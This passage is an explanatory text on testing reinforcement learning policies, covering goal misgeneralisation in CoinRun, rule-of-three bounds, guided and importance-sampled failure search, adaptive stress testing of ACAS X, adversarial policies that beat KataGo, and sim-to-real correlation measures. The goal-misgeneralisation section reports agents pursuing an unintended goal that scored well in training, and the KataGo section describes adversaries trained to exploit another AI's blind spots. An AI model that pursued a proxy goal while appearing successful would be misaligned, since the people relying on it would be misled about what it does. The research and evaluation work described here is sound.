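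The calculation assumes that the evaluator drew the buildings at random from those of interest. If the company owns 20 warehouses and wants an average over those 20, the variation between buildings adds no uncertainty, and extra episodes make the estimate more precise. The 34 pairs in KAGE-Bench are a deliberate selection, so their average doesn't estimate the effect of a randomly chosen visual change.

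A policy can fail in some buildings even when its average performance is measured precisely. Taboga and colleagues found that their general policies controlled the temperature well in most of the 100 unseen houses but failed in a few, while the specialist policies were consistent. If a policy fails in 5% of buildings, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them, so finding the worst contexts usually requires a deliberate search.

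### When the policy has learned the wrong goal

A policy can fail in a new environment because it lacks the necessary skill, or because it uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. It can happen even if the reward is correct, which distinguishes it from reward hacking.

In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

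During training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward, so nothing in the agents' experience favoured the intended goal. Testing on new levels with the coin in its usual place wouldn't have revealed the problem, because an agent that ignored the coin could still have a generalisation gap of zero across thousands of such levels.

The success rate can be misleading even when the coin is moved. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level still collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent picked up the coin only when it happened to be on the way, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. A better measure is how often an agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level.

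More varied training makes this failure less common. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer as they placed the coin randomly in a larger share of training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training could be enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere.

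A few informative levels may still be too few. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why in terms of "distinguishing" levels, where an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still fall well short of the best return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing. An agent with the wrong goal can do perfectly on all the other levels and lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

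loss in average training return ≤ α

If α is 1%, the agent loses at most 0.01, so engineers who accept any policy within 0.01 of the best would accept this one. But if 90% of the levels are distinguishing after deployment, and the agent loses at least 0.5 on each of those, its average loss is at least 0.45. Standard training can therefore produce such an agent, though this argument does not establish how often it will.

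Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is largest. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is out of its way, so training concentrates on them. They prove that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In their experiments with small grid worlds, practical versions were more robust than ordinary training but didn't always succeed. The method requires a correct reward on the unusual levels and a way to generate them.

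If only 1% of the test levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, the average test score will hide the wrong goal, just as the training score did. Evaluators should therefore report scores on those levels separately.

Giving an agent a choice between objects can also show what it has learned to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a different object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running 100 episodes per pair and recording which object the agent reached first, if any.

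Brown and Young scored each object by how strongly an agent preferred it. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Agents trained on one object and then another often kept some preference for the first object's features, even when those features had no role in the later task. The agents were small and the mazes simple, but this result is a reason for engineers to repeat such tests whenever they retrain a policy for a new purpose.

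In the warehouse, every packing station in the training buildings might stand next to an exit door. A robot that has learned to drive to doors would then deliver every parcel correctly. To check for this, the engineers could:

1. list features that always accompany the goal in training, such as doors, bright lights or a position at the end of an aisle;
2. build test layouts that separate each feature from the packing station;
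3. record where the robot goes, as well as whether it delivers the parcel;
4. compare its success rate with that of a simple program that always drives to the suspected feature.

If the robot drives quickly and safely to a door with no packing station, it can still drive but has learned the wrong destination. If it wanders or hits shelves, the new layout has probably disrupted its driving, and the engineers can't yet tell which goal it has learned. To find out, they could move the station only a few metres from the door and leave the rest of the building unchanged.

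## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

A random sample of test buildings can miss the few where a policy fails. Failures that happen once in thousands of episodes are even easier to miss.

Before searching for rare failures, the evaluator has to define a failure precisely enough for software to detect it. In tests of aircraft collision avoidance, for example, a near mid-air collision means that two planes pass within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. For the warehouse robot, a failure could mean hitting a person at more than half a metre per second.

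The evaluator can then do three different things:

- **Measure the decline under set disturbances**, such as how far the return falls when a tenth of the scanner's readings are missing.
- **Find a failure.** A single example may be enough for engineers to start repairing the policy.
- **Estimate the failure probability**, which is the chance that an episode drawn from the intended conditions of use ends in a failure.

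Success at one of these tasks doesn't complete the others. A robot that fails 50 of 100 tests in a search won't necessarily fail half the time in use, because the search selects difficult tests.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot completes 1,000 episodes drawn at random from normal use without a failure. Its failure probability, p, could still be above zero. If the episodes are independent, the chance of no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

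(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent test episodes without a failure, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 3/n on its failure probability. For 1,000 episodes, the bound is about 0.3%. At 200 deliveries a day, a robot with that failure probability per delivery would fail about four times a week.

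Showing that the robot fails less than once in 100,000 episodes would take 300,000 episodes without a failure. Proving a car safe by driving it is very expensive for the same reason. A single failure in n episodes raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then change the policy, they have to restart the count.

The rule also requires independent episodes, and episodes in the same building aren't independent. If the 1,000 episodes came from 20 buildings, and the robot either always fails in a building or never does, n is only 20 and the bound is about 14%.

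### Performance under set disturbances

In a disturbance test, the evaluator chooses a type of disturbance, such as sensor noise, delayed actions or a push, and runs the policy from the same start states at several strengths, beginning with no disturbance. A plot of return against strength shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point.

The result depends on whether the disturbances are random or come from an adversary, a program that learns to lower the agent's return. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested agents that had learned poker and other games by playing against themselves. In a 50-state version of Leduc, a simplified poker game, an adversary that made some of the agents' moves unavailable did 2.2 times as much harm as removing moves at random. In a 5,531-state version, it did 4.8 times as much. Further training didn't help the agents recover.

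*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compared controllers that steer the turbines in a simulated wind farm while an adversary falsifies their sensor readings. The most robust controller had trained in an arms race with a series of adversaries. Even in its worst case, the farm produced 8% more power than it did without steering. The other controllers' worst cases were losses of 32% and 39%.

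An adversary trained to attack one policy may be less effective against another, so a comparison should also test each policy against one trained to attack it. Disturbance tests don't give a failure probability, because the evaluator chooses the disturbances without regard to how often they occur.

### Learning from weaker agents where to look

When an agent passes almost every test, the results contain few failures to guide a search for more. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed much more often.

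The experiments used two simulated tasks, with five agents for each. In one, a humanoid body starts in a random standing pose and fails if its head drops below 70 centimetres. In the other, a car drives around a randomly shaped track and fails if it hits a wall. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training itself, for a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

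Their search works as follows:

1. During training, record each episode's start conditions, the stage of training, the amount of random exploration and whether the agent failed. Discard the earliest episodes, when failures are very common.
2. Train a second neural network to predict the probability of failure from the other recorded information.
3. Draw many possible starts from the normal distribution (10,000 poses or 1,000 tracks) and select the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. This is cheap because it doesn't involve running the agent.
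4. Run the final agent from that start. If it succeeds, go back to step 3.

The table shows medians across the five agents. Each saving is the median of the agents' individual savings, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the medians above it.

| | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random tests | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 33 | 5 |
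| Saving in episodes | 3,100 times | 198 times |
| Time, random tests | 77 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Time, guided search, including training the predictor | 76 minutes | 6 minutes |

Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starts that had caused failures in training, most recent first. This reduced the median for the humanoid to about 10,000 episodes, but it found no failures for one of the five agents. An agent can learn to handle particular starts and still fail from similar ones.

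The guided search assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, though not necessarily at the same rate. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one from every pose, the predictor can still rank the poses correctly. But the final agent may have a weakness that earlier agents lacked. For example, early versions of the warehouse robot might hit shelves in narrow aisles, while the final version fails only when overtaking another robot, which the early versions never tried. A search guided by the early failures would keep testing the final robot in narrow aisles rather than when overtaking.

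This assumption is riskier when the records come from a different agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, point out that tests designed around one agent often work poorly on another. Their method updates the predictor with results from the agent under test. It also draws a fixed share of the tests at random from normal conditions, so that it would reach every kind of failure with enough testing, although a limited number of tests may still miss some.

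### Estimating the probability with weighted tests

Hard starts can also make an estimate of the failure probability more precise, provided that the evaluator corrects for testing them too often. This method is called importance sampling. Each result gets a weight:

weight = (share of such starts in use) / (share of such starts in the tests)

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the total number of tests.

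Suppose that 1% of the warehouse robot's errands have hard starts, such as a crowded loading dock, and that it fails on 2% of these. From all other starts, it fails once in 100,000 episodes. Its failure probability is then

0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00021

or about one failure every 24 days at 200 deliveries a day. In 10,000 random tests, the evaluator would expect only two failures and would have a 12% chance of seeing none.

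Now suppose the evaluator draws half the tests from hard starts. The weights are 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for hard starts and 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for ordinary ones. The variance of a single weighted result is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

0.5 × 0.02² × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1.98² × 0.00001 − 0.00021² ≈ 0.0000236

A random test has a variance of about 0.00021. The weighted tests reduce this about ninefold, so the evaluator can get the same precision with about a ninth as many episodes.

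Most of the remaining variance comes from the ordinary starts, which contribute about 0.0000196, compared with 0.000004 from the hard starts. In 10,000 weighted tests, the evaluator would expect about 100 failures from hard starts and 0.05 from ordinary ones. If no ordinary start fails, the estimate will be about 0.0002, which is nearly correct. But in about one in 20 such sets of tests, an ordinary start will fail and double the estimate by adding 1.98 / 10,000, or about 0.0002.

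When no ordinary start fails, a standard error calculated from the results will be too small, and the rule of three describes the uncertainty better. With no failures in 5,000 ordinary tests, the failure rate from ordinary starts could be as high as 0.06%, about three times the estimate for all starts together.

Concentrating too heavily on hard starts can be worse than testing at random:

| Share of tests from hard starts | Weight, hard | Weight, ordinary | Variance compared with random tests |
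|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in use | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 31% | 0.03 | 1.43 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 | 4.7 |

The best share is 31%. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when evaluators draw each start in proportion to its frequency in use multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. Those probabilities are unknown in practice, so they used their network's predictions. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every start that could fail has some chance of being selected. With few tests, however, an estimate that relies on rare, heavily weighted failures will usually be too low.

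Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 guided episodes, instead of 510,000 random ones, to estimate the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% reliability. For driving, they needed 750 instead of 11,000. These reductions, 34-fold and about 14-fold, are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because the estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

They also used the method to choose among 50 checkpoints of a humanoid agent. After as many as 500,000 random episodes in total, 36 of the checkpoints had never failed, so random testing gave no basis for ranking them. Guided testing found a policy more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so keeping the last checkpoint would have been a poor choice. Evaluators use similar weights to judge a policy from records of another policy's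 actions.

### Finding the most likely route to a failure

So far, the search has chosen only the start of each episode. Many failures depend on what happens later, such as when a person steps into the aisle. If a search can also choose every later event, it can almost always cause a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment and leave no time to react. Engineers need to know which of these failures are likely.

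Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that looks for the most probable sequence of events leading to a failure. It treats the search itself as a reinforcement learning problem. At each step, a search agent chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's manoeuvre, while the system under test responds normally. The search agent receives

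- log P(x | s) at every step, where P(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance in state s;
- a bonus if the episode ends in a failure;
- a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft, if it doesn't.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest return among those that end in failure is the most probable. The miss distance guides the search towards failures before it has found any.

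Suppose the warehouse robot hits someone if a worker steps out without looking, which has a probability of 0.01. It also hits someone if a wheel slips, the scanner misses a reading and another robot brakes late, three independent events that each have a probability of 0.1. The log probability of the first route is log 0.01 ≈ −4.6, and that of the second is 3 × log 0.1 ≈ −6.9. The first route is ten times as probable, so it scores higher in the search.

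Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that engineers had calculated by working backwards from possible collisions. The search couldn't access much of the simulator's internal state, so it controlled the disturbances indirectly, by choosing seeds for the simulator's random number generators at each step, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains. Repeating the same seeds replayed the same encounter.

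The researchers looked for near mid-air collisions involving two or three aircraft and reported their findings to the developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, to find encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Engineers could compare a retrained warehouse policy with the old one in the same way. ACAS X has since become an international standard, after a long validation process of which stress testing was only one part.

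The probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely route to it. If 1,000 different routes to a collision each have a probability of one in a million, the chance of a collision is one in 1,000. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues therefore treat finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability as separate goals in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

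### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In a game, the opponent is part of the environment, so one way to search for failures is to train a new opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

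The adversary won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, even though it was not good at Go in general. In the best-known attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around some of its opponent's stones, misjudges the danger and loses the whole ring. Human experts learned to use the same attack without a computer's help, and it also worked on other superhuman programs. KataGo's high average score against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness.

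Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the improved version never lost to the original adversary. But with further training, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took only 8% of the computation used for the defence. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
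- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary then won 81% of games at a moderate search setting, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.
- **A different type of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. It was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

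KataGo lost less often when it examined more positions per move, but one adversary still won 56% of games against it at 65,536 positions per move.

Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect it comes from self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its blind spots. The 2026 results on missing moves are consistent with this, since those agents also learned by self-play, though in games far smaller than Go.

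### Searching without a training history

Uesato and colleagues' method requires records from training, which an outside evaluator may not have. Many other methods search for episodes with low rewards instead, on the assumption that these are close to failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) shows why this can fail with a well-trained agent. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful episode earns exactly 500, so an episode that nearly failed earns the same reward as an easy one.

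In their method, the tester first uses knowledge of the task to decide which starts should be hardest, such as a cart already moving fast near the edge of the track. The program tests those first, then spreads tests evenly over the remaining possibilities. Lin and colleagues compared it with other methods on four agents that failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests. The table shows the average number of tests each method needed to find the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

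| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest starts first | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random tests | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz, guided mainly by low rewards | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| G-Model, in which a generative model proposes tests | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

MDPFuzz did much worse than random testing in Cart Pole but was the best method in Mountain Car, where low-reward starts surrounded the failures. The figures for MDPFuzz leave out 2,000 preparatory episodes. Lin and colleagues had expected the hardest starts in Mountain Car to be in the middle of the valley, but the failures were some distance away, which slowed their method. On the humanoid, its lead over two other reward-guided methods was not statistically significant.

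They also mapped the failures of nine agents on the three simpler tasks. Many failures formed clusters where people would expect them, but others were isolated points elsewhere, which only evenly spread tests are likely to find. Every test ran with the same random seed, so the study doesn't show how often the same start would fail under different random events.

When tests on the real system are expensive, a cheaper system can help to select them. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, pair a target system, such as a physical robot, with a proxy, such as a simulator. A failure in the proxy may not occur in the target, and the reverse is also true. Their method therefore:

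1. runs a few tests on the target and trains a model to predict how badly it will do in other situations;
2. adjusts the predictions using results from the proxy, with more weight if these correlate closely with the predictions for the target;
3. picks situations that seem likely to cause failures and differ from those already tested;
4. runs them on the target, updates the model and repeats the process.

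In one experiment, each method had 30 tests to find failures in a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. About 60% of the new method's tests produced failures, compared with 50% for an existing method. The most severe failures occurred in about 20% of the new method's tests and none of the existing method's. These figures come from only two repetitions.

Across their experiments, Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as with other methods. The proxy helped more when it correlated more strongly with the predictions for the target. In a test of planning software for cars, the correlation near failures was about 0.15, and the proxy added little. In a test of whether software could detect vehicles in images, the correlation was about 0.5, and using the proxy raised the share of tests that found failures from 14% to 24%.

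### Unrealistic failures and deliberate attacks

An engineer can fairly discount a failure found by search if the situation is impossible or if no policy could have succeeded in it. For example, a robot can't avoid a person who falls from a shelf directly in front of it. To check that success was possible, Lin and colleagues trained other agents that could pass the tests their subjects had failed. Uesato and colleagues drew all their starts from the usual distribution of starting conditions, so every failure they found could occur in ordinary use.

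Realism is harder to ensure when the search controls other vehicles. Sitorus and colleagues tested a ship's collision avoidance system by having a search agent steer other ships into its path. In earlier work, search agents that controlled a ship's movements directly produced jerky, implausible courses. The new method has the agent choose waypoints instead. It can set a new waypoint only after the ship reaches the previous one, and each waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination. The reward also discourages sharp turns. These rules make the encounters more plausible, but they could exclude a real captain's panicked manoeuvre.

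The likelihood of a situation in ordinary use matters less if someone might create it deliberately. Almost nobody would have played the ring attack against KataGo by chance, but once people knew about it, they could use it in every game. If a thief could stop the warehouse robot by holding up a reflective sheet, the owner would need to fix this no matter how rarely such sheets appear in the aisles.

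### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because the search method is poor. In Mountain Car, random testing found 56 failures in 100,000 tests, so failures were not especially hard to find. Yet 19 of 20 searches with G-Model found none in 100,000 tests each. Similarly, KataGo won every game against the original adversary, but a new adversary soon beat it.

Evaluators can make a negative result more meaningful by first trying the search on a policy with known failures, such as an earlier checkpoint. If the search misses those failures, finding none in the final policy is little evidence that it has none. Evaluators should also train new adversaries against the final policy, not only reuse old ones. A report should state how many tests the search ran and what it could change. Some tests should always be drawn at random from normal use, since the rule of three applies only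 to those.

Proving that no failure exists requires formal verification, which considers every possible outcome under a set of assumptions. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe such checks on neural networks that store a compressed version of the ACAS X table. A program can prove, for example, that a network always recommends climbing when the other aircraft is below and both are flying level. Lee and colleagues note that exhaustive methods scale poorly to large, complex systems, so engineers often have to simplify the system or check only part of it.

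### When the conditions of use change

A failure probability is valid only for the distribution of conditions behind it. In the warehouse example, hard starts made up 1% of errands. If the dock gets busier and their share rises to 5%, the failure probability becomes

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101

That is nearly five times as high, or about one failure every five days, although the policy hasn't changed. The evaluator can calculate this without new tests by changing the weights, as long as the failure rate within each group stays the same. If the company installs a new type of shelf, those rates may change, and the robot needs new tests.

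The distribution should therefore come from records of actual use where possible. Katz and colleagues describe how aviation researchers built statistical models of aircraft encounters from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. The models preserve relationships between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. There may be too little data for new types of aircraft, so researchers have to rely on expert judgement. An evaluator without enough data can calculate the failure probability under several plausible distributions and report the range.

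## Judging how well a simulator predicts real performance

Most of the tests described so far run in a simulator, where a robot can complete thousands of episodes overnight without damaging anything. The results help the warehouse owner only if the robot behaves similarly on the real floor. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in a simulator and its performance in the real world.

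### Where the gap comes from

A simulator can differ from reality in many ways, and each can cause its own kind of failure:

- Contact and friction: simulators only approximate how objects bend, slide and grip. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, simulated a robot arm that threads a rope through a clip. When they gave the whole rope a single stiffness, instead of values fitted to a video of the real rope, it failed to enter the clip.
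- Motors: Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, sent a simulated arm the commands that a real arm had used to pick up a drinks can. With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm took a different path and missed the can.
- Delay: suppose the warehouse robot drives at 2 metres per second and needs 0.2 seconds to react to a scanner reading. On the real floor, it travels 40 centimetres before it starts to brake. A simulator without the delay would make a policy that leaves a margin of 30 centimetres look safe.
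- Sensors and rendering: a policy called Octo-Base never managed to pick up the can in Li and colleagues' simulator while the robot arm had its default colours. After they recoloured the arm to match the real one, it succeeded in 29.3% of episodes.
- Missing people and events: if simulated workers only ever walk upright along the aisles, no test will reveal that the robot overlooks someone kneeling behind a pallet.
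- Exploited errors: Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, studied agents that had trained in a simulator where a robot slides along any wall it hits. The agents learned to cut corners by sliding. The real robot stopped whenever it touched a wall.

A simulator can overstate or understate real performance. Sliding along walls made agents look better than they were, while the wrong arm colours made Octo-Base look worse. An evaluator therefore can't just subtract a fixed safety margin from every simulated score.

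### Ranking, success rate and rare failures

An evaluator might want a simulator to predict which policy is best, how often a policy succeeds, or how often it fails in some rare and serious way. Evidence that it can do one of these is not evidence that it can do the others. Suppose the warehouse engineers test five new policies in both worlds, with enough episodes to make chance errors negligible:

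| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 88% | 70% |
| 3 | 84% | 72% |
| 4 | 90% | 74% |
| 5 | 86% | 76% |

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation coefficient, r. If xᵢ is the simulated score of policy i, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The correlation coefficient r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. For these five policies, r is 0.99, even though the simulated success rates are too high by 17 percentage points on average. Adding the same amount to every simulated score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves r unchanged, so it doesn't measure such errors.

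The high correlation comes almost entirely from policy 1, which performs badly both in simulation and in reality. Without it, r is exactly 0. The simulator's scores can be used to rule out policy 1, but they don't help in choosing among the other four.

Rank correlation, ρ, compares only the order of the policies. If there are n policies without ties, and dᵢ is the difference between policy i's two ranks, then

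ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n·(n² − 1))

Here ρ is 0.5, a better warning than r. But ρ treats all mistakes in the order alike, whether the two policies are nearly equal or one of them is useless. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how much the mistakes matter:

1. For each policy, find the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it.
2. Record the largest difference in real success rate between the policy and any of these, or zero if there are none.
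3. Average these numbers over all the policies.

Policy 2 beats policy 5 in the simulator but is 6 points worse in reality, so both get a 6. Policies 3 and 4 each get a 2, and policy 1 gets a 0. The MMRV is 16 / 5 = 3.2 points, or 0.032. This low value means that the ranking mistakes would reduce the owner's real success rate only slightly. If the owner installs policy 4 because it has the highest simulated score, its real success rate is only 2 points below the best available but 16 points below the simulator's forecast.

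MMRV can also favour a simulator in which most policies fail. Zhang and colleagues compared their rope simulator with a standard one in which nearly every policy failed. The standard simulator had an r of only 0.237 and an MMRV of 0.270. A version of their own simulator with uncorrected colours had a much better r, 0.714, but a worse MMRV, 0.343. They explain that consistently low scores produce fewer ranking violations. In the published formula, a tie in the simulator counts as a violation only for the worse of the two policies.

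Accurate success rates don't guarantee a correct ranking either. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built a fast simulator with simple graphics for testing whether robots can pick up objects. One policy succeeded in 79.9% of simulated attempts and 83.2% of real ones, and another in 20.9% and 25.0%. Both simulated rates were within 5 points of the real ones, although the weaker policy's real rate was uncertain by about 15 points. With only two policies, r is always 1 or −1 unless their scores are tied, so it would add nothing. The results don't show whether the simulator could correctly rank two policies with real success rates of 80% and 83%.

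A simulator's predictions of rare failures are even harder to check. Suppose policy 5 injures someone once in 100,000 simulated episodes but once in 1,000 real ones. The difference changes its success rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so none of these measures would detect it. By the rule of three, confirming the simulated rate would take too many real trials to be practical. Engineers can still use a simulator to find failures and then try to reproduce them, but the failure probability it gives applies only to the simulated warehouse.

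### The first comparisons of simulated and real robots

Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether the winner of a 2019 navigation contest, held entirely in a simulator, would also win on a real robot. They scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles and built a copy of it in the contest's simulator. They then tested nine policies, all trained by reinforcement learning, on the same five routes in each of three layouts, three times each, both on the robot and in the simulator, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

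The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in the simulator, although their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also rewarded short routes, had a correlation of 0.60 between simulation and reality, but the simulated scores still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

Kadian and colleagues then tried different simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random motor error. The best combination, with no sliding and no motor error, raised the correlation for success to 0.844 and reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order to five. Real motors are imprecise, but the researchers suggest that their model of motor error didn't match the real robot.

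They chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine policies and real runs that they used to report the result. The 0.844 is therefore probably too high, for the same reason that the best checkpoint's score is. Testing the chosen settings on new policies would be fairer. With nine policies, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval around 0.844 is also wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97.

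Li and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, building a simulator, SIMPLER, to test policies that had already learned from real robots. Most of these policies, like most of those in the later studies described below, learned by imitating human demonstrations, but evaluators can use the same measures for policies trained with rewards.

Li and colleagues made the simulated arm move like the real one by replaying recorded commands and adjusting the stiffness and damping of the joints until the two paths matched. They also placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. For six policies on three kinds of task, r averaged 0.924 and MMRV 0.056. The policies' prediction errors on recorded demonstrations were much less predictive of real performance, with an r of 0.308.

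Making only part of the scene look realistic could be worse than making no visual corrections. In a test of opening and closing drawers with three policies, MMRV was 0.087 without corrections. It rose to 0.142 when the background and drawers looked real but the arm did not, and fell to 0.050 when all three looked real. Li and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent appearance interfered with the policies.

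They also tested a prediction from the simulator on a real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy, RT-1-X. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with results they already had.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies report high correlations for a wider range of tasks. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) generates simulated rooms from panoramic photographs. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics simulator with a neural network that generates video. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators, using policies that choose movements from camera images and written instructions.

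| Study | Policies | Tasks | Trials | r | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 to 16 checkpoints per task, from four types of policy | 3 | 16 to 27 real per checkpoint | 0.90 to 0.94 | MMRV 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Lu and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 100 simulated and 20 real per policy, task and condition | 0.91 | Not reported |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Varied tasks from RoboArena | 4,186 simulated | 0.989 | ρ 0.970 |
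| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, best simulator | 5 | 9 | 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real in the whole study | 0.785 | ρ 0.700, MMRV 0.030 |

Other recent figures are similar. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) reports a mean r of 0.911 and a mean MMRV of 0.018 for five types of policy on seven tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) reports an r of 0.971 for four training methods on four tasks when the training data came only from robots. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports an r of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real episodes, but its results for opening and closing things are less certain because they are based on fewer real episodes.

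High correlations can hide large errors on individual tasks, as the results from Lu and colleagues show. They plotted each policy's average over three tasks, separately for familiar and unfamiliar rooms and objects. These are the success rates of one policy, SmolVLA, when both the room and the objects were new:

| Task | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out tableware | 40% | 55% |
| Opening a microwave | 44% | 75% |
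| Folding cloth | 38% | 5% |
| Average | 41% | 45% |

The averages nearly agree because the errors cancel out. Based on the simulator's results, we would expect a robot to fold laundry successfully more than a third of the time, but the real robot managed it once in 20 attempts. The simulated and real networks also learned from different demonstrations, 100 per task in the simulator and 50 on the real robot. The r of 0.91 therefore shows that learning methods do similarly well in simulation and on the real robot, which is weaker evidence about how one fixed policy will transfer.

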